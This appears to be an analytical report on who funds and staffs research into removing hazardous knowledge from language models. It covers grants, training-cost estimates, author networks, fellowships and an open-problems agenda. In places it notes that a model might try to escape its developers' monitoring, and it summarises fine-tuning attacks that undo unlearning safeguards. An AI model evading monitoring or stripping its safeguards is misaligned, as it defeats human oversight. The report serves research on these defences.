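Patel's account on the site shows four donations totaling $150,000. Three regrantors gave about $29,000 of this in December 2025, according to *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's public list of grants. Marcus Abramovitch gave $24,110 after a call of about 45 minutes. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, and Ryan Kidd gave $2,500 each. Kidd is also the chief executive of MATS, which had already supported the work. The remaining $120,890 came from outside the regranting program, and the account doesn't list the donor's name.

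Abramovitch wrote that Patel had good reasons for wanting to do the work outside a major AI company but did not say what they were.

### What the larger funders ask for

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes much larger grants than those made through Manifund. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applications closed on April 15, 2025.

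The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, describes 21 research areas and stars the foundation's favorites. "Robust unlearning" is listed but not starred. Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training appear under a starred area on new ways to prevent a model's worst behavior. Pretraining data filtering isn't one of the 21 areas. The foundation expected to fund some work outside the list but gave priority to projects on it.

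The guide adopted the standard of researchers who had tested unlearning and found it inadequate. It cited Łucki and colleagues, among others, as showing that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove information. To qualify, applicants had to plan a test like Deeb and Roger's, in which the attacker may use any means to recover the removed facts. Applicants whose methods only make a model refuse more reliably would have to seek funding under another heading.

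The foundation saw two uses for unlearning. It could remove knowledge of virology, to make biological weapons harder to build, or knowledge of how AI companies monitor their models, in case a model tried to escape that monitoring. The call was mostly about AI systems that might pursue goals of their own, which may explain why a method aimed largely at human misuse didn't get a star. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased toward areas its grant evaluators already knew.

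The leading AI companies support outside research through the AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023 with over $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Schmidt Sciences, the investor Jaan Tallinn and two other foundations. The announcement lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, which received more than $5 million in total. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and none of the projects has "unlearning" or "filtering" in its title. Most of the biology and hacking projects test what models can do.

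One of the 11 is close to the subject of removal. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received money to measure what it called the "safety-adversary gap." Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, published FAR.AI software that compares models with safeguards to versions without them. Judging by the titles, the toolkit looks like a result of that project. Dombrowski is the WMDP author whom the Long-Term Future Fund had supported.

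Three other funders are harder to compare:

- **Schmidt Sciences**, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, started its own AI safety program in early 2025 with $10 million, in addition to its gift to the AI Safety Fund.
- **UK AISI** announced £8.5 million in 2024 for research on "systemic" safety, which concerns the institutions and infrastructure around AI more than the knowledge inside a model.
- **The Survival and Flourishing Fund**, which mainly gives away Tallinn's money, distributes tens of millions of dollars a year. It chooses among general applications instead of publishing a list of technical topics.

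### Who supports the main nonprofits

The Center for AI Safety has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which gave it about $5.2 million in 2022 and $4 million in 2023 for general support. General support leaves the choice of research to the recipient, so these grants don't show that the foundation chose to fund unlearning. Hendrycks's progress report on Manifund lists circuit breaking and TAR among the results and mentions plans to publish virology tests, but it gives no funding amount.

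SecureBio has also received money from Open Philanthropy. Its grant from the AI Safety Fund is for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Through the fund, Anthropic and OpenAI are helping to pay for tests by an organization whose virology questions they use on their own models. They have good reason to want such tests, but SecureBio is less independent of them than a supplier paid only by foundations would be.

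EleutherAI began in 2020 as a volunteer group. When it became a nonprofit in 2023, its backers included Stability AI, Hugging Face and Lambda Labs, which all had a commercial interest in open models or in renting out the chips to run them. CoreWeave had supplied computing power for EleutherAI's early models, well before the gift that helped with *Deep Ignorance*.

### The cost of training one model

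The contract for *Deep Ignorance* covered all the pretraining, so it doesn't show what a single model cost. That can be worked out from the number of calculations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For one of the study's models, this gives:

- Operations = 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

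O'Brien and colleagues measured an average speed of 558 trillion operations per second on each Nvidia H100 chip. At that speed, the computation would take about 11,300 chip-hours, but the team reports using about 15,632, or 38 percent more.

The difference comes mostly from saving memory during training. Chips normally store many intermediate results until they need them to adjust the parameters, but the team had the chips discard some and recalculate them later. This and smaller factors raised the true count to about 8.32 operations per parameter for each token, or 3.14 × 10²² in total. The measured speed includes the repeated calculations, so the total must too. With the higher figure, the arithmetic matches the reported chip-hours, or about five days on 128 chips.

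Patel's budget can be used to estimate the price of computing. Sixteen chips running for six months provide about 70,000 chip-hours, so $150,000 works out to $2.14 per chip-hour. Her $75,000 budget gives the same rate. Her H200s are a newer version of the H100 with more memory, so they should cost at least as much per hour as H100s. The table also uses the $4 rate from Maiwald and colleagues' study of protein models.

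| | Chip-hours | At $2.14 | At $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 15,632 | $33,500 | $62,500 |
| One run of the filter | 2,880 | $6,200 | $11,500 |

At either price, training one of these models cost less than a third as much as writing the WMDP benchmark. A well-funded university group could afford it, but would also have to pay people who know how to run 128 chips at once.

The team released several models, however, which required four runs of the first training phase and six of the second, for a total of 2.3 trillion tokens. That is about 4.2 times the computation for one model, or between $140,000 and $261,000 at the two rates. The rest of the $476,000 probably went on trial runs, failed runs and a higher hourly price, since large clusters rented for a short time tend to cost more.

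Testing a filter's effect costs far more than using the filter, because researchers must train a separate model for each version, plus one on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues hope that falling chip prices and better software will bring more researchers outside companies into this work.

### Why filtering takes more time than its operations suggest

O'Brien and colleagues put the filter's computation at 0.83 percent of the operations needed for training. The share is much larger when measured in chip time. Their filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18 percent of the chip-hours needed to train a model.

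The two figures don't cover quite the same work. The 0.83 percent includes preparing the classifier as well as running it:

| Task | Operations | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing synthetic documents with a large model | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Labeling web documents with a large model | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Filtering the data for both phases | 7.70 × 10¹⁹ | 0.25% |

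If the day and a half covered only the last task, each chip averaged about 7 trillion operations per second, roughly one seventy-fifth of its training speed. If it covered all four tasks, the chips still ran at less than a twentieth of their training speed.

O'Brien and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the filter's design suggests several causes. Its first stage looks up words on ordinary processors, and the count of operations excludes that work. If the chips were reserved for the whole run, they would have stood idle during that stage. The cluster also had to read and write more than 400 million documents. And the classifier is a small model that reads documents of very different lengths in chunks, which makes it hard to keep a powerful chip busy. Training uses large, uniform batches that suit the hardware much better.

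An 18 percent share of chip time is still manageable, and better scheduling would probably reduce it a great deal, for example by doing the word search on cheaper machines first. The share should also fall for larger models, because the computation for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same text, would need about ten times the computation for training and none extra for filtering. The synthetic documents and labels, which account for over two-thirds of the filter's operations, could also be reused for the next model.

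### How funding shapes the questions

A research field with few funders tends to study what those funders already understand. Unlearning had a dedicated grant in 2024 and a place on Open Philanthropy's list in 2025. Filtering had neither, though a study the size of *Deep Ignorance* would have been well within the foundation's usual grant range. The funders were only partly responsible. Li and colleagues passed over filtering partly because most people who use a model have no say in its pretraining, and unlearning was far cheaper to try. Still, an independent reviewer might have asked earlier whether unlearning was the right method to fund.

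In 2021, Hendrycks proposed teaching AI systems to forget hazardous capabilities, and in 2024 he recommended the funding, advised the team and co-authored the resulting work. The money was for consultants and contractors, so there is no sign that he gained from it personally. The risk was that nobody with a different view would examine the plan. His recorded doubts were about whether the team could carry it out in time, not whether multiple-choice questions would measure knowledge well. O'Brien and colleagues later found that models could guess many of the answers from the options alone. A skeptical reviewer could have asked for that check before anyone spent the money, though reviewers at the time might well have accepted the format because it was standard.

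Manifund argues for letting one expert decide mainly on the grounds of speed and knowledge. Manifund (2025) says it can get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a recommendation. It also argues that regrantors make more speculative grants than a committee would because they decide alone and answer for the results. In its 2026 appeal, Manifund adds that no professional grantmaker can know every promising researcher, and that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000.

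WMDP supports part of this argument. An expert in the subject backed a doctoral student and an undergraduate, and their test was public within months of the executive order that prompted it. A slower grant process could easily have come too late. Manifund now counts WMDP among its successes because it became the standard test of hazardous knowledge in unlearning research. That shows that the grant was influential, but not that it steered researchers toward the best method. Manifund made the claim while raising money, and it had chosen most of its listed successes with the help of a ranking by Anthropic's Claude.

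Disclosure is the main protection against conflicts of interest. Manifund's form asks regrantors about romantic, professional, financial, housemate and family ties to the people they fund. Manifund also publishes the regrantor, recipient, sum and reasons for each grant. It advises regrantors to use another funder, such as Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, for grants unsuited to publication. Hendrycks's conflict is easy to find because he declared it to an unusually open funder, and similar conflicts elsewhere may be harder to see. Disclosure lets outsiders take a conflict into account, but it doesn't bring anyone else into the decision.

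The funders also fund one another. In *April 2023* (2023), the Long-Term Future Fund discusses its $200,000 grant to Manifold, the forecasting company whose founders went on to start Manifund, and welcomes the team's plans for regranting. The fund had also supported MATS, so when Chen and Kidd later gave to Patel's project, two organizations that had received money from the same fund were backing the same researcher. Their $5,000 made little difference to a budget of $150,000. The greater concern is that researchers with unfashionable ideas may apply to several funders that are all advised by people with much the same views.

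Company money could narrow the range further. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the AI Safety Fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are four of the companies that paid into the fund, then took over. Manifund expects much more money from people at Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 it asked regrantors who work at AI companies to pay part of their grant budgets themselves. Many of its best regrantors have been AI company employees, and they know which technical problems matter. But they would also decide which outside researchers get paid to check whether their employers' safeguards work.

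## People, fellowships and joint papers that connect the groups

Seven works cover most of the approaches to removing hazardous knowledge: the WMDP benchmark, *Deep Ignorance*, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the study of token-level filtering, the March 2026 list of open problems for open-weight models, the protein study and *DETER*. Together they have 105 authors from 44 organizations, but only eight authors and eight organizations appear on more than one work. Author lists understate the contact between the groups, much of which happens through fellowships and informal advice.

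### What the author lists show

The table uses the affiliations authors listed on each work. The last row counts organizations that appear on only one work and have no row of their own.

| Organization | WMDP | Deep Ignorance | SGTM | Token filtering | Open problems | Protein models | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| University of Oxford | | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
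| Stanford University | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Center for AI Safety | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | |
| Carnegie Mellon University | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | |
| MIT | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | |
| SecureBio | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | |
| Anthropic | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | | | ✓ | | | | |
| EleutherAI | | ✓ | | | | | |
| ERA Fellowship | | | | | ✓ | | |
| Scale AI | ✓ | | | | | | |
| Broad Institute | | | | | | ✓ | |
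| EPFL | | | | | | | ✓ |
| Others | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

UK AISI, Oxford and Stanford each appear on three works. *DETER* has no organization in common with the other six.

Two papers from the same organization often have no author in common. Different Stanford researchers worked on each of Stanford's three papers, and the same is true of Anthropic's two. UK AISI staff worked on *Deep Ignorance* and on the protein study, but nobody worked on both.

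Of the eight people who appear twice, seven signed the list of open problems. Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had worked on WMDP, while Stephen Casper, Yarin Gal, Geoffrey Irving, Robert Kirk and Kyle O'Brien had worked on *Deep Ignorance*. The eighth, Lennart Justen, worked on WMDP and the protein study. The list of open problems is mainly a review, and signing a review takes much less joint work than training and attacking models. Without the list, Justen would be the only person connecting any two of the works.

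### What co-authorship misses

SGTM and the token-filtering study have no author in common, but their acknowledgments show ties between the teams. Shilov and colleagues thank Alec Radford for discussions and feedback, and Rathi and Radford thank Alex Cloud, an SGTM author, and Nathaniel Li, who co-led WMDP. Both teams also thank John Hughes, who is an author of neither paper, for help with computing. Rathi and Radford estimate that their project would have taken about ten times as long without him. They also credit conversations on the tenth floor of Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. One SGTM author worked at Constellation.

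Groups also share unpublished results. In the SGTM paper, Shilov and colleagues thank the AE Studio team for showing them early results on gradient routing. That team published its study of removable modules in July 2026, about seven months after the SGTM paper. Cloud and Cem Anil of Anthropic co-wrote both papers.

Published methods can also connect groups that have never worked together. At EPFL, Glarou and Jaggi followed Rathi and Radford in using medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, pretraining on the same collection of educational web pages, and attacking the models with PubMed text. The shared setup makes the two sets of results easier to compare, but any weakness in medicine as a proxy affects both.

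The connections also depend on which works the table includes. Anjali Gopal, a leading author of WMDP, and Nina Panickssery, an author of SGTM, both co-wrote the write-up of Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment. Adding that experiment to the table would connect WMDP to Anthropic's localization work through these two people.

### Researchers with several affiliations

Affiliations also change between papers:

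| Researcher | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Casper | UK AISI, with an MIT email address (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) | MIT (open problems, 2026) |
| Kyle O'Brien | EleutherAI (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) | ERA Fellowship (open problems, 2026) |
| Lennart Justen | MIT and SecureBio (WMDP, 2024) | Broad Institute (protein models, 2026) |
| Yarin Gal | UK AISI and Oxford (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) | UK AISI and Oxford (open problems, 2026) |
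| Xander Davies | UK AISI and Oxford (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) | None of the seven |

Only Justen appears to have moved from one group to another without overlap. Casper already used his MIT address while working with UK AISI, and ERA was already paying part of O'Brien's costs when he led the filtering at EleutherAI.

These overlaps make the table misleading in places. EleutherAI has no mark for the list of open problems, even though O'Brien is its second author and Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's director, discussed drafts with the team. Oxford has the same three marks as UK AISI, but every Oxford author on *Deep Ignorance* and the list of open problems also worked at the institute. Only the protein study included Oxford researchers who didn't work there, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook. Counting institutions therefore overstates how many independent groups have looked at a result.

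### How fellowships turn a question into a paper

A research fellowship gives a newcomer a few months of pay, a computing budget and an experienced mentor, who often has a question in mind already. Two programs account for most of the fellowship work on removal. MATS offers these terms for its winter 2027 fellowship, and Anthropic for its 2026 groups:

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
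| Length | 12 weeks | 4 months |
| Stipend | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month |
| Computing | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work | About $15,000 a month |
| Mentors | Researchers from several companies, nonprofits and government institutes | Anthropic researchers |

Mentors shape selection at MATS from an early stage. For summer 2026, applicants first filled in a general form, which took an hour or two. Those who advanced went through some combination of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on which mentors they had applied to. Selection lasted about as long as the fellowship itself, from mid-December, when applications opened, to early April, when the last decisions were made. MATS extends more than 80 percent of its fellowships by 6 to 12 months.

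Anthropic started its fellowship program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, in December 2024 according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic says it cares much more about applicants' ability to do research than about their credentials, and it doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. After selection, fellows are matched with a project and a mentor. Projects must fit Anthropic's research priorities, mostly use tools available outside the company, such as open models, and aim for a public result.

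Anthropic's fellows work mainly with public tools, so they can publish their code and results without revealing anything about the company's products. This helps explain why they have published so much about removing hazardous knowledge even though outsiders know very little about Claude's training data.

The SGTM paper grew out of a mentor's question about how well an improved version of gradient routing would handle mislabeled data. Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler had helped introduce gradient routing in 2024, and both were at Anthropic by the time of the SGTM paper. Igor Shilov, a fellow who also had a post at Imperial College London, took on the question with another fellow, from the University of Edinburgh, and two Anthropic researchers jointly advised them.

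The programs' contributions to removal research vary a good deal:

- **MATS** supported two of WMDP's 57 authors, Neil Rathi's work on token filtering and Krishna Patel's project on switching off expert modules.
- **The Anthropic Fellows Program** produced SGTM and also supported Rathi and Patel.
- **ERA** helped to fund O'Brien's work on *Deep Ignorance*.

The idea for *Deep Ignorance* does not seem to have come from ERA, since O'Brien and colleagues credit it to Biderman. Rathi's paper lists his affiliations as Anthropic and Stanford and mentions the two fellowships only in the acknowledgments, so a program's role can be easy to miss.

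Computing budgets limit which questions fellows can take on. At the current maximum, a MATS fellow gets about $44,000 for computing over 12 weeks, and an Anthropic fellow about $60,000 over four months. Either sum might pay to train one model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, but measuring a filter's effect takes at least two, which would require an extension or outside money. The models in the SGTM and token-filtering studies were much smaller.

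Computing budgets are growing, however. In summer 2026 MATS offered $12,000 for the 12 weeks, little more than a quarter of the new maximum. MATS added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026. The track's first fellows were due to finish on December 4, so it is too early to say whether they will work on removal.

MATS says it has trained 446 fellows over four years and that they have co-authored more than 150 papers. Anthropic says that more than 80 percent of the fellows in one early group produced papers. The programs also lead to jobs, and over 35 percent of Anthropic's past fellows later joined it full time. This spreads expertise quickly, but a fellow who hopes for a job has some reason to avoid projects that would embarrass the mentor's employer.

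### The March 2026 list of open problems

Agenda papers influence a field by turning scattered results into a list of questions that new researchers can choose from and funders can cite. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which Casper and colleagues published in a machine learning journal, is one example. It lists 16 problems in five categories, ranging from choosing training data to tracing a model after release.

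Twenty-two people signed it, including four each from MIT and UK AISI. The signatories include designers of removal methods, such as Hendrycks and Zico Kolter, and people who have broken them, such as Peter Henderson of Princeton. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal also signed, as did researchers from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and Demos, a British think tank. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or the large Chinese developers signed, though most of the proposals would need their cooperation.

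Some of these agendas share authors. Casper, Gal, Kirk and Sören Mindermann had also signed the January 2025 list of open problems in unlearning, led by Fazl Barez. Casper, Mindermann and Bengio helped write the first Singapore Consensus later that year. A priority that appears in all three documents may therefore have the support of fewer people than it seems to.

Casper and colleagues also read the documentation for the most downloaded model from each of ten leading organizations that released open-weight language models in 2025, to check what developers disclose. Six of the ten mentioned choosing training data for safety, though some of those passages were about stages after pretraining. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing its model against tampering before release. The team warns that a developer may use a method without mentioning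 it.

They say progress is lacking because companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models, and because the work is risky for researchers, who know that any defense will hold only up to a point. Some developers also put legal or technical obstacles in the way of people who want to test their safeguards in good faith.

### Its questions about training data

The effect of filtering may depend on the type of harm. Filtering worked on biology in public studies, but OpenAI researchers found one filter ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues say such results are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering. They left open how well filtering works for hacking, among other harms, and Moonshot's later results on hacking were modest. The July study of removable modules comes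 closest to a direct comparison because it covered several hazardous subjects in the same models.

The agenda also asks how to extend filtering to larger models, other languages and other kinds of data. Mistakes are expensive because a developer may not learn that a filter failed until the end of a long training run. The evidence is clearest on model size. Rathi and Radford, the AE Studio team, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, though they tested only a modest range of sizes. The protein study extended the evidence beyond text, but none of the later works in the table tests a filter on text in several languages.

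The hardest question about training data is whether a model can infer hazardous knowledge from the harmless material that a filter leaves in. The protein models trained without data on a virus family learned little about it, though they picked up something from similar proteins in other organisms. These results are a limited guide to what a strong language model could infer from ordinary textbooks.

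### Its questions about tamper resistance

Casper and colleagues want unlearning that lasts, because in other groups' tests even the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. In their agenda, they suggest training against a wider range of attacks, studying models that never learned a subject, and applying defenses for longer or during pretraining.

*DETER* tried the last of these eight months later, with promising results in small models. Only its designers have reported attacks on it, so it still needs the kind of outside test that earlier defenses failed.

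Another proposal is to teach a model false information about a hazardous procedure, so that any instructions it gives are wrong. Existing methods for changing a model's beliefs often fail in new situations, and changing one fact can disturb others. O'Brien and colleagues had already tried this without success, and none of the later works in the table revisits the idea.

The agenda also covers models that can look things up. Human experts find answers online more easily than novices do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be worse at searching for it. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models. They also wanted a defense that works against supplied information and, unlike circuit breaking, survives fine-tuning. Later work has left both points open. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share filtering's weakness here, and Maiwald and colleagues warn that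 filtering may work less well on protein models that look up related sequences, but neither team tested this. The effect of lookup is probably the most pressing gap, since current AI agents search routinely.

Casper and colleagues also question, in a separate group of problems on evaluation, whether resistance to thousands of steps matters much if an attack takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. The protein study has since reported that such attacks on its own models cost little.

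It is unclear how much of the later research the agenda prompted, since neither Maiwald and colleagues nor Glarou and Jaggi cite it. The protein study's researchers may have learned of its questions through colleagues at UK AISI, although none of the agenda's four signers there co-wrote the study. The EPFL researchers more likely started from the filtering and unlearning papers they cite, which the agenda's signers had also read.
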